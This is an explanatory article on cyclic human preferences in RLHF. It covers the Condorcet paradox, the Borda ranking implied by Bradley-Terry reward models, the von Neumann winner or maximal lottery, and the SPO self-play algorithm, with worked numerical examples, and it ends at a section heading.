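# The von Neumann winner and cyclic human preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback

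## How group preferences form cycles, and what a reward model does with them

The von Neumann winner is a way to choose among options when a group's preferences form a cycle: most people prefer a to b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a. No single option is best, so the winner is a lottery, a set of probabilities over the options, that beats or ties every option on average. Miroslav Dudík and colleagues named it in 2015, but social choice theorists, who study group decisions, already knew it as the maximal lottery or minimax winner. It matters for training language models because the usual method reduces human comparisons to one score per answer, and such scores cannot represent a cycle.

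### From comparisons to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they like better. Developers use many of these choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer a single number. Then they train the language model to produce answers that score well.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer y to answer y′ depends only on the gap between their scores r:

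P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

The notation y ≻ y′ means that a random person prefers y to y′. The reward model gives each response a score, and the probability of y ≻ y′ depends on how far y's score is above y′'s. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the gap is 1, and 88% when the gap is 2. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the log-odds of a against c must equal the log-odds of a against b plus those of b against c. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

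The second stage maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This penalty is called KL regularisation because it measures the drift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The optimal model's probability for each answer y is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(β·r(y)), where r(y) is the answer's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A larger β favours high-scoring answers more strongly.

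*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this set-up makes annotators interchangeable. If two of them disagree, the fit treats the disagreement as noise around a shared scale of quality. That is sometimes accurate, but sometimes annotators disagree because they want different things.

### Consistent people, circular majorities

Suppose 40% of people rank three answers a, b, c from best to worst, 35% rank them b, c, a, and 25% rank them c, a, b. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The first and third groups prefer a to b, a majority of 65%. The first and second groups prefer b to c (75%), and the second and third prefer c to a (60%). This is called the Condorcet paradox, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

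The margin of such a majority is the share on one side minus the share on the other, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Here a beats b by 0.30, b beats c by 0.50, and c beats a by 0.20.

A score that respected all of these majorities would need r(a) > r(b) and r(b) > r(c), hence r(a) > r(c). The 60% who prefer c to a require the opposite. More data will not help, and neither will a bigger network, because the argument makes no use of where the scores came from. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved the converse as well: if no pair ties and the majorities contain no cycle, some score gets every majority right. (Counting how many rivals each option beats will do.)

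### What the Bradley-Terry fit returns

The fitting procedure has to return something, though, and what it returns turns out to follow an eighteenth-century voting rule. An option's Borda score is its average chance of winning against a randomly drawn alternative. For the example:

| | against a | against b | against c | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 65% | 40% | 0.525 |
| b | 35% | – | 75% | 0.55 |
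| c | 60% | 25% | – | 0.425 |

Give the Bradley-Terry fit unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and let it assign any score to any answer. It will then rank the answers exactly by Borda score. The proof is short. Differentiate the fitting loss with respect to the score of one answer y and set the result to zero. This gives

average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

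The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. Here z ranges over all the answers, including y itself; comparing y with itself counts as a tie and doesn't change the Borda order. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so ranking the answers by r(y) gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity back to Zermelo, with several later rediscoveries, including one by Bradley and Terry. The early versions assumed that the data followed the Bradley-Terry formula. The theorem doesn't need that assumption, so it applies even when preferences form a cycle.

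With the scores constrained to sum to zero, solving these equations for the example gives about 0.07 for a, 0.13 for b and −0.20 for c. The fit predicts that 52% of people prefer b to a, but only 35% do, and that 57% prefer a to c, but only 40% do. It reverses two of the three majorities, while the order a, b, c would have reversed only one.

Training then magnifies the error. The reward for b exceeds the reward for a by less than 0.07, but if β is 100 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives b about 800 times as often as a. Without the penalty, it always gives b, although 65% of people prefer a.

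Choosing b is not obviously a mistake. Only a quarter of people rank it last, against 35% for a and 40% for c, and Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring this kind of broadly acceptable compromise. The better objection is that the choice depends on things unrelated to what people want, such as which pairs the developers happened to collect. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) shows this using a population with the same three rankings. With the numbers above, the fit puts a on top if the comparisons of a with c are left out, b if those of a with b are left out, and c if those of b with c are left out.

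Near-duplicate answers cause a similar problem, and language models produce many paraphrases. If we add an answer b′ that people cannot tell from b, then a has two opponents that it beats 65% of the time. Its Borda score rises to 0.567 while b's falls to 0.533, so a replaces b as the winner.

Many developers also replace the percentages with the majority verdict before fitting the reward model. The result is the Copeland rule instead of the Borda rule, so options are ranked by how many rivals they beat. Each option in the example beats exactly one rival, so the scores tie and the outcome depends on the starting model. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, liken reward models in general to Copeland winners. That comparison fits models trained on majority verdicts, but when the percentages are kept, the sum of margins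 in their formula ranks options by Borda score.

### Trouble without a cycle

If majority preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can match the majority's choice on every pair. Even without a cycle, preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry formula, which requires the log-odds of preferring A to C to equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus the log-odds of preferring B to C.

In a second population, 55% rank three answers x, y, z, another 35% rank them y, z, x, and the remaining 10% rank them z, y, x. There is no cycle, because x beats both rivals with 55% and y beats z with 90%. An option like x, which a majority prefers to each of the others, is a Condorcet winner. In the reward model, however, odds of 11 to 9 for x over y and 9 to 1 for y over z imply odds of 11 to 1 for x over z, or 92%, while the true figure is 55%. The model can't match all three percentages, and its fitted rewards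 rank the answers by Borda score, which is 0.55 for x and 0.675 for y. So y gets the highest reward, even though more than half the population ranks x first.

A different fitting rule could fix this case, since there is a score that agrees with every majority. In the 40/35/25 case the majorities form a cycle, so no score can agree with all of them, whatever the fitting rule. How much this second kind of failure matters in practice depends on how often cycles occur.

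### How common cycles are

Liu and colleagues proved that if at least three labellers each draw a ranking of n responses at random, with all rankings equally likely, the probability that their majority preferences contain a cycle is at least 1 − c₁·exp(−c₂n), for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. This probability therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The result also holds under the Luce model, in which each response has a weight and responses with larger weights tend to rank higher, provided the weights stay within fixed bounds. Cycles are much rarer with only three responses, where about 6% of the possible mixes of the six rankings produce one.

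The theorem is less damaging to reward models than it sounds, because its cycles occur in panels of a fixed size and come from chance in who is on the panel. Under the Luce model, a random person ranks response i above response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where the λs are the weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with r equal to the logarithm of λ, so a large enough population of such people has no cycle for a reward model to miss. The assumption excludes blocks of people who share a ranking, which the 40/35/25 example depends on. It also excludes responses so bad that everyone ranks them below the good ones, because bounded weights give every response some chance of being ranked above any other.

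A cycle anywhere in the list counts. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of preferences, so anyone looking for the best response can ignore the cycle.

Measured rates need care too, because a recorded cycle can be noise. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used two OpenAI models in place of human annotators to compare answers from trios of chatbots, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of instructions, with the highest rate where the three chatbots were closest in quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that three coin flips would produce. Part of the cause was position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. After averaging over all instructions, Xu and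 colleagues found no majority cycle among 20 chatbots, although the log-odds were still not additive. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a cycle rate of 10.8% for a small Llama 3 judge.

These judges are old by now, and the rate of cycles seems to fall as models improve. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, let 20 models choose which of two tasks to carry out, and found fewer cycles in the more capable ones. This evidence is indirect, because the models were choosing tasks rather than judging answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces some cycles to a single model switching between several consistent orderings, so not every machine cycle is noise.

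Psychologists have argued for decades over whether one person's preferences can form a cycle. In 1969 Amos Tversky offered eight students pairs of gambles, 20 times each, in which the gamble with the larger prize had the lower chance of winning. Some students' most frequent choices formed a cycle. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected that one person can produce such a cycle by switching between consistent rankings, just as a group can by combining its members' rankings in Condorcet's paradox. They imagine an academic who always meets her student at the nearest of three places. She teaches in a different building each day, so her choices over a term form a cycle even though her ranking on any given day is consistent.

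A person who moves between consistent rankings must still satisfy P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) − P(x ≻ z) ≤ 1. The 40/35/25 population meets this limit exactly, since 0.65 + 0.75 − 0.40 = 1. Someone who picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time and x over z only 70% of the time violates it, even though those choices contain no majority cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues found one statistically significant violation among Tversky's eight students, whom he had selected from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles. They then tested 18 unselected people on three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting data sets failed the test, both from the same person.

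*Risky decision making* likewise reports that recent studies did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. Ranyard and Taylor interpret the evidence differently in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*. Across six replications, they find many individuals whose majority choices form cycles that a model of their decision process predicts. But majority choices can also form cycles when a person's ranking shifts, so this finding does not answer the objection.

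The most direct attempt to tell cyclic preferences from noise uses response times. People take longer over close calls, so choices that come from noise should tend to be slow. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) count a preference for x over y as established only if, for every time limit, x is chosen at least as often as y among the answers given within it. They applied this test to two existing sets of gambling data and looked at the loops of gambles where it established a preference for every pair. On average, 19% of these loops were cyclic for each person in one data set and 14% in the other. In a typical cycle, a person accepts a series of small cuts in the prize for slightly better odds, then gives up all the extra odds at once for the original prize.

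The inference assumes that a stronger preference always means a faster answer, by the same rule for every pair. *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015) had also challenged how the original researchers identified people with cyclic preferences in one of the data sets. On balance, some people probably do have cyclic preferences over gambles designed to produce them. It is unclear whether the same people would have cyclic preferences over three chatbot answers.

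Cycles across people can arise even when no individual's preferences are cyclic. They are the more plausible kind in RLHF, but they are harder to count. Regenwetter and colleagues tested 107 pooled data sets from earlier experiments and found only four significant violations of their inequality. That is evidence about individuals, since the 40/35/25 population, which has a majority cycle, would pass the same test. Finding a majority cycle requires several people to judge every pair among the same three answers. Preference data for language models are usually far too sparse for that, and the measurements of Dudík and colleagues come from search ranking.

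Pásztor and colleagues came closest, using reward models in place of people. They fitted one model to each of the five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) in HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings of chatbot answers. When the five models voted on 20 answers per prompt, 57% of prompts had a majority cycle. However, 20 answers contain 1,140 possible trios, and one cyclic trio is enough to count a prompt; a third of all prompts had between one and nine cycles. The voters also represented criteria rather than people, and the models matched the human ratings only 59% to 78% of the time. People who weigh those criteria differently could well produce cycles in the same way, but the 57% is not an estimate of how often they would.

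## The von Neumann winner: definition, calculation and properties

Write M(a, b) for the margin of a over b. Then M(b, a) is the same number with the opposite sign, and every option has a margin of zero against itself. A von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities w, one per option, that satisfies

Σₐ w(a)·M(a, b) ≥ 0 for every option b

In words, a random person will prefer an option drawn with probabilities w to any fixed option b at least half the time. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) arrived at this definition in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* while studying dueling bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins.

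### Why a winner always exists

Two players each pick an option in secret. The second player then pays the first the margin of the first player's option over the second's (if the margin is negative, the first pays the second). One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same list under the same rules.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has a value v. If the players may choose at random, the first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever the second does, and the second has a strategy that holds the first to at most v on average. In a symmetric game v must be zero. If v were positive, the second player could use the first player's strategy and also earn at least v on average, but the two players' payoffs must sum to zero. The same argument with the roles reversed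 rules out a negative v. Some set of probabilities therefore earns at least zero on average against every option, as the definition above requires.

The conditions are all linear in w, so the winner can be found quickly by linear programming. There is usually only one winner. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) notes that it is always unique when an odd number of voters each rank the options without ties.

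The von Neumann winner has an older name, the maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) lists later rediscoveries by political scientists, economists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Kreweras used only the direction of each majority, not its size, so his version gives every option in a three-way cycle a probability of one third. The version defined here can give them unequal probabilities.

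### The rule for a three-way cycle

Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The definition then sets one condition for each opponent:

- against a: w(c)·M(c, a) ≥ w(b)·M(a, b)
- against b: w(a)·M(a, b) ≥ w(c)·M(b, c)
- against c: w(b)·M(b, c) ≥ w(a)·M(c, a)

All the margins here are positive. Chaining the three conditions together gives w(a) ≥ w(a), and if any one of them were a strict inequality, the chain would give w(a) > w(a), which is impossible. So all three must be equalities, and their solution is

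w(a) : w(b) : w(c) = M(b, c) : M(c, a) : M(a, b)

Each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the 40/35/25 population these margins are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. They happen to sum to one, so they are the weights of a, b and c.

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (weight 0.5) | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| b (weight 0.2) | −0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| c (weight 0.3) | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |
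| weighted sum | −0.06 + 0.06 = 0 | 0.15 − 0.15 = 0 | −0.10 + 0.10 = 0 |

The lottery ties every option exactly. It gives the least weight to b, although b is the Borda winner and 35% of people rank it first, compared with 25% for c. c gets more weight than b because, as the column for a shows, b loses to a by 0.30 and c beats a by only 0.20, so the lottery needs three parts of c for every two parts of b to tie a.

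The weights are therefore a poor guide to popularity, and an option can even gain weight as it loses support. Suppose 5% of the population, all from the group that ranks c, a, b, swap their second and third choices. Support for a over b falls from 65% to 60% and the other majorities stay the same, yet a's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

The guarantee also holds only on average over draws. The lottery picks c 30% of the time, and 75% of people prefer b to c.

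### Condorcet, Copeland and Borda winners

If one option beats all the others, it is called the Condorcet winner, and it is also the only von Neumann winner. A lottery that put any weight on another option would lose to the Condorcet winner on average. In the earlier population with answers x, y and z, the von Neumann winner therefore always picks x.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which removing a losing option changes the Borda winner. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red wins seven pairwise votes and blue six, so the Borda rule picks red. Without green, it picks blue. The maximal lottery picks blue in both cases, because removing an option with zero weight doesn't change the lottery. Removing an option with positive weight can change it. In the 40/35/25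 population, for example, a gets all the probability once c is removed.

The von Neumann winner is also stable when an option is duplicated. Adding a copy of b changed the Borda winner in that population, but the von Neumann winner still assigns probability 0.5 to a and 0.3 to c, and the two copies of b share the remaining 0.2. Copeland winners lack this stability. In an example from Dudík and colleagues, three options form a cycle and each beats everything else, so all three are Copeland winners. If we duplicate the first, the option that beats it gains a win, while the option that loses to it gains a loss and is no longer a Copeland winner, however ties are counted. The von Neumann winner keeps one third on each of the other two options and splits the last third between the duplicates.

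The rules can disagree without any duplicates. The following margins, also from Dudík and colleagues, give one such case:

| | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | vs 5 | Rivals beaten | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.95 | 2 | 0.455 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.53 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.54 |
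| 5 | 0.95 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.445 |

Option 4 beats the most rivals and has the highest Borda score, but the von Neumann winner gives it zero probability and gives options 1, 2 and 3 one third each. This mixture ties with each of those three options and beats option 4 by about 0.03 and option 5 by about 0.02. Option 4 is excluded only narrowly, since people prefer the mixture to it just 51.7% of the time. But if option 4 were chosen outright, a much larger majority, 75% of people, would prefer option 1.

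### From options to policies

In practice the best option often depends on context, such as who is searching the web and for what. A policy is a rule that picks an option in each context. Dudík and colleagues treat every policy as if it were a single option, and define the margin between two policies π and ρ as an average over contexts x:

M(π, ρ) = average over x of Mₓ(π(x), ρ(x))

Here Mₓ contains the margins between options in context x. Swapping the two policies still flips the sign of the margin between them, so the existence proof still applies. For any finite set of policies, some probability distribution over them beats or ties every policy in the set.

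Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, instead calculate a separate, slightly smoothed winner for each context. Apart from the smoothing, the two approaches agree when every possible policy is available. A rival policy can pick the strongest reply in each context, so a lottery that loses in any one context also loses overall to some rival. The approaches can differ when the set of policies is restricted, because a distribution over policies may lose in some contexts but win by enough in others to compensate.

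### How often the winner has to mix

Dudík and colleagues tested how much randomness the winner needs, using 136 rankers (programs that order web pages) from a Microsoft data set. To compare two rankers, they blended their results and used a simulated user's clicks to decide which ranker won. The user was modelled on someone looking for general information about a broad topic. They then drew more than a million random subsets of the rankers and solved the game for each.

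A Condorcet winner became rapidly less likely as the subsets grew, but the von Neumann winners still used few rankers. The vast majority used one or three, fewer than 0.03% used five, and none used more. In over 99.9% of cases the mixture included at least one Copeland winner, so disagreements like the one in the five-option example were rare.

A von Neumann winner normally has an odd number of members. Its average margin against itself is zero, and none of its members can beat it, so every member must tie it exactly. This gives one equation per member. When the number of members is even, these equations normally have no solution except all zeros, so a lottery with an even number of members requires a coincidence among the margins.

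These figures come from simulated clicks on search results, so they are weak evidence of how often people's preferences over chatbot answers would require a mixture. But Brandl and colleagues also cite small mixtures in simulated elections with up to 30 candidates, where the von Neumann winner included fewer than four candidates on average.

### Merging groups and adding variants

So far the case for the von Neumann winner rests on its not losing. Brandl and colleagues give a different argument, based on two consistency conditions for any method of group choice:

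- Population-consistency: if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, the combined group should be able to choose it too.
- Composition-consistency: replacing an option with several variants of it should leave the probabilities of the other options unchanged. The variants should divide the original option's probability in the way the method would choose among them alone.

The second condition applies when every voter ranks the variants next to each other, so that all the variants compare the same way with any other option.

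The Borda rule satisfies only the first condition, and several rules that always elect a Condorcet winner satisfy only the second. Brandl and colleagues proved that no rule without lotteries satisfies both, given mild assumptions such as continuity and a requirement that ties be rare. Among rules that allow lotteries, only the maximal lottery satisfies both.

The maximal lottery satisfies population-consistency because the margins of a combined group are a weighted average of the margins in its parts. A lottery that no option beats in either part is therefore unbeaten in the combined group. This argument depends on the exact size of the margins. A variant that cubes every margin first still satisfies composition-consistency, but it can violate population-consistency when there are four or more options.

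The original proof worked with fractions of a population. Brandl and Brandt extended it to electorates with a specific number of voters and showed that it needs an unlimited number of possible options. If only five options were possible, some other rules would also satisfy both conditions.

People might still not accept a lottery. Brandl and colleagues concede that using one to elect a US president would be highly controversial, and suggest that lotteries suit frequent, minor decisions, such as where a group of coworkers has lunch. Choosing a chatbot's answer to a question it gets thousands of times is arguably more like choosing where to have lunch, at least when the answer matters little.

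### Near-copies and small shifts in the population

Adding an exact copy of an option leaves the other options' weights unchanged, but Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy can change the lottery, however close the copy is. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer a to b, so the lottery always picks a. Now add b′, a paraphrase that a handful of people like slightly better than b, enough for 50.1% to prefer b′ to a. The paraphrase beats both a and b, so the lottery now always picks b′.

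This kind of jump happens only when the contest is nearly tied. In the 40/35/25 population, a close enough copy of b could take over b's weight of 0.2, but the weights of a and c would barely change. So the objection is serious for the probability of a single wording but less so for the total probability of all wordings of an answer, unless the contest is very close.

Changes in the population raise the same problem. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a case with three models and two groups of users. English speakers rank model 1 first, model 2 second and model 3 last. Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. All margins within each group are 0.6. If English speakers make up 51% of users, model 1 gets all the probability. If they make up 49%, the pooled preferences form a cycle, and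 the three-option rule gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5% each. A two-point change in the mix of users therefore moves about half the probability to model 3, which English speakers like least.

A stable winner can still serve some groups badly. When Khalaf and colleagues pooled votes from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, the maximal lottery assigned all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did markedly worse in some languages than in others. They propose choosing the lottery with the best worst-case result across groups. On the same votes, this lottery spread the probability over four models.

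### How strongly people care

Margins measure how many people prefer one answer to another, but not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 51% of people value answer a at 0.01 and b at 0, while 49% value a at 0 and b at 1. If everyone always picks the answer they value more, a is the Condorcet winner and the von Neumann winner gives it all the probability, although the average value of b is about 96 times as high.

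Whether this happens in practice depends on how people choose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses by a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are those utilities multiplied by a number η. The larger η is, the more reliably people pick the answer they value more. If someone would choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, η is about 4.60. With that η, the 51% in the example above who barely care would choose almost at random and the 49% would nearly always choose b, so b would win with 73%. Under this assumption, the percentages partly reflect how strongly people feel.

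Gölz and colleagues measure a rule by its distortion, the highest average utility that any choice could achieve divided by the average utility that the rule achieves, in the worst case over populations. With unlimited comparisons, the distortion of the maximal lottery is

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 when η is large. For η = 4.60 it is 2.34, so the lottery always achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility.

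The proof turns the lottery's one guarantee into a statement about utility. Write U for average utility. The choice curve is steepest in the middle, where people are nearly indifferent, and this gives the bound

P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ η·(L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y))

Here L = 1/4 is the curve's slope at the centre, before multiplying by η, and ℓ, which is smaller, is the average slope between indifference and the largest possible difference in utility. The lottery beats or ties the best answer, so the left-hand side is at least zero when x is drawn from the lottery and y is the best answer. Therefore U(best)/U(lottery) is at most L/ℓ, which equals the formula above.

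No rule can guarantee less distortion if each person makes only one comparison and there are many options. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example in which a small minority values one answer at 1 and a large majority slightly prefers every other answer to it. They choose the group sizes so that every pair of answers splits 50–50. The answer the minority cares about therefore can't be identified from the data, so the remaining loss comes from the comparisons themselves.

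RLHF without a drift penalty picks the Borda winner, and its distortion is higher. The distortion grows at least as fast as η and at most as fast as η². At η = 4.60, it is above 2.34 and at most 5.50.

The gap widens when training must keep the model within a fixed KL distance of the starting model. A lottery that solves the same game within that limit keeps the η/2 guarantee relative to the best model within it. The distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η, and it has no upper bound if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently.

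The exponential result relies on an unusual data set, in which most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the remaining answers wrongly. Developers often compare answers sampled from the starting model, and for that case Gölz and colleagues know only that the distortion can be about as large as η. How much larger it can get is an open question.

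## Finding the winner by self-play: the SPO algorithm and its tests

When we know every margin, linear programming finds the von Neumann winner directly. But usually we have to learn the margins from comparisons, and there may be too many policies to list. The alternative is to play the game repeatedly and use a learning rule to adjust the probabilities.

### Two learners

Dudík and colleagues set two learners against each other. In each round, both see the same context and each picks an option. The learner whose option wins a comparison gains what the other loses. Both run Exp4.P, a no-regret algorithm, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Exp4.P suits this game because it needs feedback only on the option it picked and its guarantee holds even when an opponent controls the rewards.

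The regret of this method, Sparring Exp4.P, is how much better the best single policy would have done against the options the two learners picked. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over T rounds with K options and N policies is at most proportional to √(K·T·ln(N/δ)). The regret per round therefore shrinks like 1/√T, and so does the gap between the winner and the average of one learner's distributions.

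This bound depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to assign one of 10 options to each of 100 contexts, but the natural logarithm of that number is about 230, so the learners need a manageable amount of data. But computation is a problem because Exp4.P keeps a separate weight for every policy.

Dudík and colleagues also give two algorithms that avoid the list of weights by calling an ordinary classification program, but their regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2022) achieves √T regret with efficient computation, assuming that the true margins belong to a known class of functions.

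### Why one learner is enough

When each learner is a large neural network, training two against each other doubles the memory needed and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues proved that a single learner can find the von Neumann winner by playing against itself, and named the resulting method Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO).

Let p and q be the two learners' probabilities in some round, and write M(p, q) for the average margin when we draw one option from p and the other from q. The proof starts with both learners and shows that they never differ:

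1. The first learner's loss for picking option a is −M(a, q). The second learner's loss for picking a is M(p, a).
2. Swapping the two sides of a comparison flips the sign of the margin, so M(p, a) = −M(a, p).
3. If p and q are equal, both learners therefore face the same loss for every option.
4. Two copies of one algorithm that start from the same probabilities and receive the same losses make the same update. (If the algorithm uses random numbers, we give both copies the same ones.)

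If the learners start out equal, they stay equal, and we can drop one of them. The other now plays against its own current probabilities pₜ, and its average loss in every round is zero because any lottery ties itself. The no-regret property says that no fixed option b would have done much better over T rounds:

M(b, p₁) + … + M(b, p_T) ≤ Reg(T)

Here Reg(T) is the algorithm's regret bound. Dividing by T and flipping the sign gives

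M(p̄, b) ≥ −Reg(T)/T for every option b

where p̄ is the average of p₁ to p_T. This is the definition of the von Neumann winner, apart from an error that goes to zero as T grows. (Swamy and colleagues state the error as 2·Reg(T)/T because they add up the errors of both players.)

For standard algorithms, Reg(T) grows like √T, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The error shrinks faster, roughly like 1/T, if one option beats every other by more than some margin Δ and no margin among the rest exceeds Δ.

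### A few rounds on the 40/35/25 population

Hedge is a simple no-regret algorithm. In each round it multiplies every option's probability by the exponential of its reward times a step size, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. In SPO the reward is the option's average margin against the current probabilities. For the 40/35/25 population, with equal starting probabilities and a step size of 1, the first rounds go like this:

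| Round | Probability of a, b, c | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | +0.033 | +0.067 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 0.344, 0.355, 0.301 | +0.046 | +0.047 | −0.109 |
| 3 | 0.359, 0.372, 0.269 | +0.058 | +0.027 | −0.114 |
| 5 | 0.405, 0.382, 0.213 | +0.072 | −0.015 | −0.110 |

In round 1 every option is an equally likely opponent, so the rewards rank the options by Borda score, as a reward model does, and b comes first. A reward model would keep those scores for the rest of training, but SPO recalculates them as the mix of options changes. As b becomes more common, a gains because it beats b. By round 5, a is the most common option and b's reward is negative. Once a is more than two and a half times as common as b, c's reward turns positive and c starts to recover.

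All three rewards are zero only at the winner, where a, b and c have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The learner's probabilities circle this point without settling on it, but their average approaches it if the step size is small enough for the number of rounds.

### From single choices to whole trajectories

A robot or a game player takes many actions in a row, and people may want to judge the whole sequence, called a trajectory. SPO needs only a judgment of which of two trajectories is better, and that judgment can depend on anything in them, including features that no sum of per-step rewards can express. Swamy and colleagues call such preferences non-Markovian.

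In theory, SPO scores each trajectory by its average margin against trajectories from the current policy, and runs a separate copy of Hedge for every possible history of situations and actions. With H steps and K actions per step, the error after T rounds is proportional to H·√(log K / T). No computer could run this version on a realistic task, so the practical algorithm approximates it:

1. Run the current policy once to get a new trajectory.
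2. Compare it with each trajectory in a queue of recent ones (typically 10), and take the average margin as its reward.
3. Divide this reward equally among the steps of the trajectory.
4. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Add the new trajectory to the queue and drop the oldest.

Dividing the reward equally does not change which policies are best, because the shares add up to the original reward. But the same action in the same situation then earns different amounts in different trajectories, which could make it harder to learn the value of a situation. Swamy and colleagues still found that dividing the reward sped up training considerably.

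The queue works only if all trajectories are attempts at the same task. When tasks vary, as with prompts to a chatbot, the algorithm has to sample at least two attempts at each task and compare them. If people make the comparisons, developers can freeze the policy, collect a batch of pairs and submit them for judgment together. The guarantee still holds as long as the batches grow more slowly than √T.

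The practical algorithm departs more seriously from the theory by returning only one policy, the best on validation data, while the theorem is about the average of all the policies that training produces. When preferences form a cycle, that one policy may be far from the winner. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) criticize SPO in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* because its underlying learning rules converge only on average, and keeping many large models to average them takes a lot of storage. Later methods are designed to make the final policy itself converge.

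The theory also assumes that the policy can take the whole history into account. Suppose the winner goes left all the way half the time and right all the way the other half. A policy with memory can pick a side at the start and stick to it, but one that sees only the current situation may have to choose again at every step, and would then zigzag. Swamy and colleagues trained policies without memory in their robot experiments.

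### When the same actions can have different results

According to Swamy and colleagues, if some reward function explains people's preferences, the von Neumann winner is the policy with the highest expected reward. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) adds the condition that the environment is deterministic, so that the same actions always have the same result.

Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 1, while another earns 10 with probability 40% and otherwise earns nothing. The risky policy earns 4 on average. But if people always prefer the trajectory with the higher reward, the safe policy wins 60% of comparisons, so it is the von Neumann winner if these are the only two policies. This happens because comparisons record which trajectory is better but not by how much.

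Noisy judgments can reverse the result, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is large. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the safe policy wins only if people choose a reward of 1 over a reward of 0 more than about 83% of the time.

Wang and colleagues describe three outcomes that everyone always ranks in the same order, so the verdicts contain no noise. A safe action leads to the middle outcome, and a gamble leads to the best or the worst with equal probability. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit every comparison and make the safe action better on average, but rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit equally well and make the gamble better. No method can therefore determine from the comparisons alone which action has the higher expected reward.

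A language model writing a single answer does not face this problem, because picking a word only adds that word to the text. The problem can arise in long conversations, where the user's replies are unpredictable.

### A case where RLHF and DPO miss the winner

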